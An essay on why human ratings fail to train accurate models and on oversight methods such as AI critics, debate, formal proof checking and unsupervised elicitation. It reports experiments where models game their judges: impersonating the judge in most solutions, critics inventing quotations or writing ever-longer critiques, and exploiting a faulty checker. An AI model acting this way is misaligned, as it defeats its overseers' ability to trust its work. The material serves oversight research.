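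The theory of selected functions is less reassuring. If a state's function is to track what raters accept as arthritis, years of consistent approval for the wrong answers could give the model a state that represents a broader category that includes the ailment in the thigh. The word "arthritis" in its answers would still have its ordinary English meaning, so the model would produce a false sentence from a state that was accurate about the broader category. A researcher who labelled that state "arthritis" would misunderstand what it represented.

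If the state's function is to track the facts, raters' approval of "arthritis" for thigh pains is at first just a series of errors. But this holds only if raters were right often enough for the facts to influence which state was selected. If they had always rewarded the broader use, the ratings would not have selected a state for tracking arthritis alone. Any such function would have to come from pretraining, where medical writers keep to the narrower use.

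A chatbot could also change the word for everyone. Grindrod allows that even a consumer might alter a naming practice if it had enough influence, like an ancient historian who succeeded in spreading a falsehood about Aristotle. People who heard from a popular chatbot that they had arthritis in the thigh might start to use the word that way, and later models would learn from what they wrote. As long as doctors kept to the old use, the chatbot's answers would remain false. If doctors eventually gave it up too, "arthritis" would change its meaning, as "Madagascar" did, and the same answers would become true without any new medical knowledge.

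## What follows from deference when raters are not experts, or experts disagree?

Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer the more accurate answer, and one question is whether someone on warfarin can take ibuprofen. A rater who knows nothing about warfarin still understands the instruction. The rater's word "warfarin" refers to the drug because of what Putnam called the division of linguistic labour, so the accurate answer is the one that is right about the drug, whatever the rater believes. But this doesn't help the rater identify that answer. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches would likewise understand a request to mark the elms in a wood, but their marks would be little use for finding the elms.

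Deference to experts therefore sets the standard that ratings should meet, but it doesn't give training the accurate ratings it needs. A rater who knows nothing about drugs will make the same choices whether the instruction is "prefer the accurate answer" or "prefer the answer that seems accurate to you", so better wording can't solve the problem. The standard still matters, because it makes a bad rating a mistake that a pharmacist could find and correct.

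### From the instruction to the model's answer

Suppose the rater sees two answers. According to the first, the patient can take ibuprofen as long as their INR (a blood test doctors use to set the dose of warfarin) stays in range, because ibuprofen barely affects it. According to the second, the patient should avoid ibuprofen because it can damage the stomach lining and interferes with clotting differently from warfarin, so it raises the risk of serious bleeding even if the INR doesn't change. The second answer is correct, but a layperson would struggle to fault the first, because the INR is a real test and the claim about it is roughly true.

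Suppose 60% of raters prefer the reassuring answer to the warning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reassuring answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model initially gave the warning 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), ideal training with the drift penalty β at 0.2 multiplies those odds by exp(−0.41/0.2), or about 0.13. The probability of the warning falls to about 35%, so the model now usually gives dangerous advice even though every rater tried to follow the instruction.

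Suppose one rater in ten is a pharmacist who always chooses the warning, and the others choose as before. The reassuring answer still wins a majority of the choices, 54%, and the probability of the warning falls to 64%. Training makes the warning more likely only if more than one rater in six is a pharmacist.

### How far behind are non-experts?

A rater with a web browser could look the drugs up. Rein and colleagues (*GPQA*, 2023) tested how much that helps with very hard questions. They asked experts to write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the same field got 65% right. Similarly educated people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web freely and averaged more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

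If people guess at random when they don't know, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. With only two options, as in most ratings, they would have been right 56% and 77% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on everyday questions, because the test's writers tried to produce questions that non-experts couldn't answer by searching. Models have since overtaken the experts on this test.

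A large panel could make up for such low accuracy if its members' mistakes were independent, but not on questions like the one about the INR, where most non-experts go wrong for the same reason.

### Can raters follow experts instead?

A rater who can ask one competent pharmacist can simply adopt the pharmacist's judgment, and the ratings then carry the signal they lacked. It is harder when apparent experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert first. He listed five kinds of evidence:

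- the arguments that the two experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- how qualified third parties rate them, including their degrees and licences
- signs of self-interest or bias
- their track records

A rater comparing two answers is in much the same position as Goldman's novice. But both answers usually come from the same model, so the rater can't use credentials, interests or track records to choose between them. The rater can use only the arguments in the answers and whatever other experts have written on the subject.

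Experts' arguments consist largely of what Goldman called "esoteric" statements, which only experts can tell are true or false. A novice may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other never manages a reply, and Goldman accepted this as some evidence that the first has more expertise. He was more wary of quick, smooth delivery, because a witness can be coached to speak that way. Chatbots call for even more caution because they write fluently about everything, and Hosking and colleagues found that people miss more errors in assertive answers.

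Agreement among experts can also mislead. Suppose X believes a claim H, and so does Y. By Bayes' rule, learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds on H by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. So a rater who finds ten websites recommending ibuprofen, all copied from the same page, has found only one opinion. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement could be evidence if, for example, they had chosen their leader carefully, but a rater would need to know that they had.

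Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because novices can sometimes check later what only experts can assess now. Today it takes an astronomer to work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a patient who recovers has some evidence that the doctor chose the right medicine out of thousands. Once some experts have proved themselves, a novice also has reason to trust the people those experts train and recommend.

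Track records help less with warfarin. Most people who take a few ibuprofen tablets with it won't have a serious bleed, so their experience would seem to show that the combination is safe. The danger shows up only when researchers compare many patients. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether a novice can reliably reach a better justified opinion by assessing the experts.

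### Which fields can outsiders test?

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen describes fields in which only experts can recognise other experts. A field is a cognitive island if outsiders can't test for expertise in it, either directly or through a linked field. The table gives Nguyen's main examples and what they would mean for hiring raters.

| Field | What an outsider can check | How a developer could choose raters |
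|---|---|---|
| Car repair, weather forecasting | Whether the car starts or the rain comes | Test each person |
| Aeronautical engineering | Whether planes stay in the air | Trust the profession's licences and peer review |
| Particle physics | Very little directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work | Trust the physicists whom engineers trust |
| High finance | Results that are slow and hard to interpret | Use track records cautiously |
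| Morality, aesthetics | Probably nothing | Rely on the developer's own judgment |

Nguyen also suggests that number theory has no test for outsiders, because a layperson can't tell a good proof from nonsense. But proof-checking software provides one, at least for proofs written in a form it can check. Programs are even easier for outsiders to test, since anyone can see whether a program runs, though it takes more skill to see whether it is secure.

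Medical fields differ in how far their claims can be tested independently. Clinical trials test claims about drugs, so a pharmacist's licence is good evidence of knowledge about warfarin, even to someone who couldn't read the trials. Psychiatry has fewer independent tests, because much of its evidence comes from patients' reports and clinicians' own judgment.

Experts can still be useful on a cognitive island. Someone with fairly good moral judgment can recognise a friend who reaches the same conclusions faster or notices things they missed. But people with badly mistaken judgment tend to choose advisers who share the mistake, and the advisers' agreement makes them more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

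Developers could easily fall into the same trap. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. If a developer chose raters this way for questions of ethics, it would tend to hire people who shared its researchers' moral errors, and no outside test would reveal the problem. Nguyen leaves open whether any field is completely isolated, but the danger grows as outside tests become scarcer.

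### When experts disagree

Even when a developer finds real experts, they may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 answers that four models gave to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm.

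Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

V(answers) is the variance due to differences between the answers, V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V(rest) is all other variance. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly consider anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI can do. Differences between the answers accounted for less than 9% of the variation in the boundaries scores.

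One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, and explained in an interview that an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Their average scores were 2.1 and 3.8, and the mean of the two, about 3, matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

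Would more psychiatrists help? The reliability of an average of k raters is

k · ICC / [1 + (k − 1) · ICC]

For boundaries, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a calculated reliability of 0.22. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", would take 32 psychiatrists. Their average would be stable, but it could still be a compromise that few psychiatrists would endorse.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for RLHF. A stricter rater lowers the ICC, but strictness cancels out when the same person compares two answers. The ICC also falls when the answers are all of similar quality, and three psychiatrists are a small sample. Still, the disagreement wasn't only about strictness. In interviews, one psychiatrist cared most about whether an answer could hurt someone, another about whether it would keep the person talking and get them to seek help, and the third about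 whether it suited the person's culture. They would presumably choose differently between some pairs of answers.

Disagreement of this kind can undermine the standard for judging answers as well as the ratings themselves. If pharmacists disagree about warfarin's effects, at least one of them is wrong, because the effects don't depend on their opinions. No comparable fact settles what counts as "appropriate boundaries", so if psychiatrists apply the phrase in incompatible ways, a rater who defers to them has no single standard to follow. The developer then has to choose one, which is closer to what Coyne calls authority than to collecting evidence.

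### When the experts' answers are wrong

Developers can avoid live disagreement by having experts write an answer key in advance, but answer keys contain errors too. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe one such key, for a test of 2,500 very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, with prizes of up to $5,000 for the best. Experts reviewed a question only if leading models had failed to answer it.

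In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used its own AI agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. Scale AI later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

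The way the organisers selected questions probably made this worse. They logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and in about 13,000 of them the models' answers didn't match the official one. Suppose 5% of the attempts had a wrong official answer, and the models never gave that same wrong answer. All 3,500 would have passed the filter, making up 27% of the 13,000. The real share is unknown, partly because some attempts were revisions of the same question, but the example shows that selecting for disagreement with a good model also selects for experts' mistakes. The same will happen with ratings if developers use experts mainly where they disagree with the model. As models improve, a larger share of those disagreements will be due to expert error.

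Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle 689. Many revisions corrected only the explanation or notation, so most of the answers weren't necessarily wrong. Among the questions they didn't accept unchanged, the reviewers judged 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they mostly couldn't decide. That fits Nguyen's account, although the reviewers had chosen to attempt repairs only in fields where they could check the result.

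When Zhai and colleagues retested models on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Many of its answers that had been marked wrong were apparently correct, or reasonable given a faulty question. But the reviewers had used AI models to help find and repair errors, which may have biased the new answers towards those that models tend to produce.

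### Giving some raters more weight

In the warfarin example, one rater in ten was a pharmacist and the reassuring answer won 54% of the choices. If the developer had counted each pharmacist's choice twice, the warning would have won narrowly. The developer would need to know which raters were pharmacists, which is easy to check from a licence. Researchers have also tried to infer which raters to trust from the ratings alone.

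Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, added a trust value α for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ[r(A) − r(B)]))

Training estimates the rewards and each rater's trust value, α, together. A rater whose choices fit the rewards being learned gets a positive α, and one who chooses at random gets an α near zero. A rater who consistently chooses the opposite gets a negative α, which reverses their choices so that they still provide information.

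But reversing the sign of every reward and every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ratings fit two opposite conclusions equally well. To choose between them, the method has to assume that most raters are reliable. When that was true in simulations, it chose correctly about 99% of the time. When Hosseini and colleagues trained simulated robots with some deliberately unreliable raters, the method also led to better results than treating all raters equally. They didn't test it on language models.

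If most raters share a misconception about drugs, the assumption fails where it matters. Suppose the method is fitted only to questions where nine raters share a misconception and a pharmacist disagrees. It will give the pharmacist a low α and may even count the pharmacist's correct choices as evidence for the wrong answers. If the data also include many ordinary questions on which all ten agree, the pharmacist will get a positive α but still be outvoted on drugs. A single α can't represent a rater who is an expert on one subject but not on others.

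Some methods let trust vary with the question. Hosseini and colleagues describe one, by Czempin and colleagues, that also uses a small set of trusted judgments to choose between versions of the trained model. Such a set could give the pharmacist more influence on questions about drugs, but someone first has to decide which judgments to trust. They can use licences and clinical trials to decide this for warfarin, but would have to rely on their own opinion on a cognitive island.

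### When the model does better than the experts

In some fields, even well-chosen experts may now know less than the model they are rating. Suppose experts in a subject get 65% of a set of hard questions right, as they did on GPQA, and a model gets 90%.

The model must then be right and a typical expert wrong on at least 25% of the questions. An expert who approved only answers that matched their own would mark the model down on all of these. This assumption is pessimistic, because recognising a good answer is often easier than thinking of one. But showing that a model beats the experts requires a reliable set of answers, and developers who have one can reward the model for matching it instead of asking experts to rate its answers.

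Open-ended research is harder to score in this way because nobody knows the answer in advance. A non-expert can see that a model has produced working code and a finished write-up, and might well approve them, but usually only someone who knows the field can judge whether the conclusions are sound.

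## How can answers be checked when no rater knows enough?

A rater who can't tell whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin might be able to judge an answer with help, for example from a second model that points out flaws in it. Methods that aim to let people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided are usually called scalable oversight. A developer could instead leave raters out and check answers against something that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a clinical trial. Or the developer could try to get the model to report what it learned from medical papers, whatever its raters believe.

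To test whether such help works, researchers need questions that the raters can't answer but somebody else can. For instance, laypeople could use a model to judge answers about drugs, and pharmacists could then mark the laypeople's verdicts. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the laypeople's and the experts'. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) credits Ajeya Cotra with proposing the idea in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues with formalising it a year later. Sandwiching needs experts to do the marking, so it can't show directly whether a method would still work once the model knew more than every expert.

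### A second model as critic

The simplest way to help a rater is to provide a written critique of the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which critiques by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The models also reported flaws that didn't exist. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at writing critiques.

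Elasky and colleagues then ran their own test with weaker models as judges. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy marked the solution right or wrong and gave arguments for that verdict. The judge had to decide whether the solution was correct. For comparison, other judges received arguments only from the model that wrote the solution, an arrangement called consultancy.

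A critic raises J, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers, if it lowers the approval rate more for wrong answers than for correct ones. In three of the five pairs of models, the critic cut the approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rejection rate for correct ones hardly changed.

In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. Five pairs are too few to establish this, and both conditions failed in the same pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

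A rater who knows nothing about drugs will find it hard to verify a critic's objections. If the critic objects that the INR measures clotting, not damage to the stomach, the rater can look that up. But the rater may have to trust the critic when it objects that the cited trial was badly designed, and then the accuracy of the rating depends on the accuracy of the critic.

Several experts could share the checking. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a 2025 paper, considers tasks that no single expert can fully verify and uses specialists' judgments about which answers are wrong. A cardiologist who can't say what is causing a patient's symptoms may still be able to say that it isn't heart disease.

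### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In training, the model that convinces the judge earns the reward. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the best way to win would usually be to defend the truth.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from 2024 that had mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates helped non-expert judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But when Kenton and colleagues removed the debaters' private access to information, judges who read a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered without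 one. So some of the benefit in Khan's experiment probably came from debaters quoting passages the judges hadn't seen.

Carro and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief, such as the belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single model arguing for one of the statements, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among participants who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single model, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

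The improvement is encouraging, but people who had read a debate still scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups also started at different levels and, judging by the percentages, had only about 90 and 80 members, so the rise within the debate group is better evidence than the gap between the groups' final scores.

Combining verdicts improved accuracy. When the researchers grouped participants and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate. Confidence was also informative for individuals. Among participants who read a debate, verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. A developer could train on only those verdicts, but would probably lose many of the hardest questions.

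Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each case after the debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, correct minorities gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and wrong minorities corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. As with Condorcet's voters, extra judges help most when they don't share errors.

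### Training models to debate

Those experiments used debate to help a judge reach a verdict. Kenton and colleagues tested using the verdicts as the reward. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF except that an AI judge scores the answers. The judge was a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed during training. The problems were mathematical, so the researchers could measure true accuracy without using it in training.

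In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The model's reward, r, was the share of votes in the solution's favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 − r, so it rose when the solution lost votes.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed near that peak.

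| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and wouldn't know when to stop.

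The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think critics will fool the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Giving the first model a chance to reply partly fixed this.

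Another of their experiments separated recognizing correct answers from convincing a judge of them. A critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. A model could likewise correctly classify an answer about warfarin as wrong and still fail to persuade a rater.

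### When the more persuasive side is wrong

A bigger worry is that models may become very good at persuading people of anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems shifted people's views on British policy questions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the questions and prepared for them. AI also raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

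The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell how accurate a persuader was, since the share of its claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt that it had lied or made things up.

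These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because nobody was there to answer the AI. An opponent changes the situation in a way that a formula like Bradley–Terry's makes clear. Let u be the persuasive skill of whoever defends the true answer, v the skill of whoever defends the false one, and t the net effect of everything else that draws the judge towards the truth. Then

P(judge picks the true answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[t + u − v]))

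If a single model argues for the false answer, u is zero, and more skill always makes the judge more likely to be wrong. If two copies of the same model debate, u and v cancel out, so the judge's accuracy depends only on t, however eloquent the debaters are. The judge is right 57% of the time when t is 0.3 and 43% of the time when t is −0.3.

The value of t is positive when a false argument contains an error the judge can recognise once someone points it out. For example, the debater who warns against ibuprofen can say that a normal INR doesn't rule out a bleeding stomach, and the judge can confirm it. If the judge can't check anything either side says, invented evidence works as well as real evidence and t is close to zero. It becomes negative when the false answer fits what the judge already believes, or when the truth takes much longer to explain. Real debates are more complicated, because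 a more skilful debater may also find a clearer way to expose an error, as Khan's results suggest.

The persuasion experiments are strong evidence against relying on a single persuasive adviser. They are weaker evidence against debate, but they are relevant to how a debate should be run. Long messages gave the AI its advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, and long critiques let Kenton's critic beat the judge. Word limits helped in both cases, but they also make it harder to explain a subtle error.

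### Letting a test decide

A test can make the rater's opinion unnecessary. For example, running a program can show whether it returns the right output. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, comparing answers with the correct ones produced the most accurate model. The developer still has to choose a good test, because a program that passes two easy tests may fail a third, and Egashira and colleagues' models learned to exploit a faulty checker.

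Experiments can play the same role for questions about the physical world, but they are often slow. Suppose 1% of patients who take warfarin alone have a serious bleed within a year, compared with 2% of those who also take ibuprofen. The number of patients a trial needs in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is roughly

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. With these invented rates, n is about 2,400. Nobody could run such a trial for every answer a model tries out in training, and deliberately giving people a dangerous combination would be unethical. Developers can use the results of past studies, but then someone who understands the studies has to decide what they imply.

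Mathematics has a much faster check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Software does the checking, and Lean is mathematicians' favourite program for it. People used to translate proofs into Lean or similar languages by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of work in total. In 2026, AI translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

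On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

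The next day, Lean's users certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

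The last check used several programs because Lean has had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks, in which all 175,187 files passed and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The proof could be correct without anyone finding it convincing or even following it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of several AI models, was still incomplete two days after the release and rested on thirteen unproved assumptions that the Lean code had already dealt with. A rater who preferred clear, familiar arguments might well have marked the proof down. The checkers were used here on a finished proof, but a developer could use the same result as a reward in training.

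Believing such a result still involves deference. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that accepting a claim because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". But Lean is closer to an instrument, like Fodor's litmus paper, than to an expert, like a pharmacist. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, so nobody has to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude.

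### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement is the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

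Nobody could prove the careless version, so the mistake would eventually be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong thing. Someone can also attach a proof of something less than the main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard looked at 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

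Checking a statement can itself take expert knowledge. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was comparatively safe to trust because it came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it the year before the proof, so nobody could have changed it to suit the proof. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

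When a layperson says "Riemann hypothesis," the words refer to whatever number theorists mean by them, as Putnam's "elm" referred to elms. But the symbols in a Lean file mean whatever its definitions make them mean, regardless of how the community uses the terms. Someone who knows what number theorists mean therefore has to confirm that the definitions match that meaning. This is still a rater's job, though a far smaller one than judging 17 million lines of proof.

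Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal statement. Warfarin's effects don't follow from axioms, and no test settles which boundaries are appropriate in a conversation about mental health. Research often mixes formal and informal questions. A program can recompute a paper's statistics, but someone has to judge whether the experiment measured the right thing.

### From easy questions to hard ones

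When neither a test nor a helper is good enough, a developer can still hope to use what the model learned from text. The weak-to-strong experiments did this with flawed labels on hard questions. Easy-to-hard generalization uses reliable labels on easy questions. A rater who can't judge the warfarin answer can still mark "Paris is in France" as true, and the developer hopes the model will apply the same standard to questions nobody can judge.

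*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on a Llama model's activations, using only true and false statements about which of two numbers was larger. Given one safe and one malicious sequence of computer commands, the probe ranked them correctly 87% of the time with a large Llama model, but only 67% with a small one.

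The method did much worse when something other than truth stood out. The researchers applied it, along with several methods that use no labels, to statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. In another test, the prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Developers would hope to avoid this kind of sycophancy by not using raters. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to their answers about political opinions as to those about arithmetic.

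Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct labels. A developer using the method on questions beyond human knowledge would have no such labels, so a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can directly measure how well training on easier tasks carries over to a task nobody can evaluate. Success on easy questions also can't show whether training has produced an honest model or an evaluation simulator.

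### Letting the model write the labels

Unsupervised elicitation does without labels from people altogether. Jiaxin Wen, who also led the study of models that mislead evaluators, developed one such method with a different group. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a base model labels a set of claims as true or false, and a search looks for the labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels is

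U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − C

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, P is the probability the base model gives to that label, C is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A set of labels scores well if the model could predict each one from the rest. Counting contradictions stops the search from simply calling everything true, since two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

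The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up, and occasionally if the score goes down, so that it doesn't get stuck early. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels.

On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, a Llama model trained on its own labels was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. When the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers, the model's own labels led to 68.0% accuracy, and labels from individual human raters led to 65.5%. On a task that people do poorly, judging which of two blog posts a man had written, people got about 60% right and the model about 80%.

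The team then trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet in this way and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with the human labels Anthropic uses in its products. It scored higher on conversation and safety but lower on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they don't show that the assistant was equally truthful.

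A set of labels can fit together without being true. "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" fits with other popular beliefs, and a model could predict all of them from what most people think. The TruthfulQA result suggests that truth was more prominent than popular belief for that model on those questions, but Canavan and colleagues' results show that it isn't always. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses debate and Wen's method as ways of finding the behaviour that is jointly most probable under the pretrained model. On that account, the standard for judging answers comes from pretraining, and so do any misconceptions that were common enough in the pretraining text.

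People still have to say what they want. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and their method did no better than chance at finding it, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. They expect that people would write the principles for a model to follow and check that it interpreted them as intended.

### Describing a better rater

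A developer might also keep the flawed ratings and tell the model how flawed they are, as Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Each training example includes a description of whoever judged it, such as "a rater with no medical training" or "a pharmacist". After training, the developer asks for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator than any described in training, perhaps a panel of pharmacologists who have read every relevant trial.

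This deliberately turns the model into an evaluation simulator, but the evaluator it simulates makes no mistakes. The model's answers will be honest if it bases that evaluator's beliefs on its own best knowledge, but not if it bases them on a popular idea of what experts say. A rater who isn't an expert couldn't tell which it had done.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and wrongly accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. The training prompts described s. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator didn't reward false agreement, a setting it had never seen. It then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

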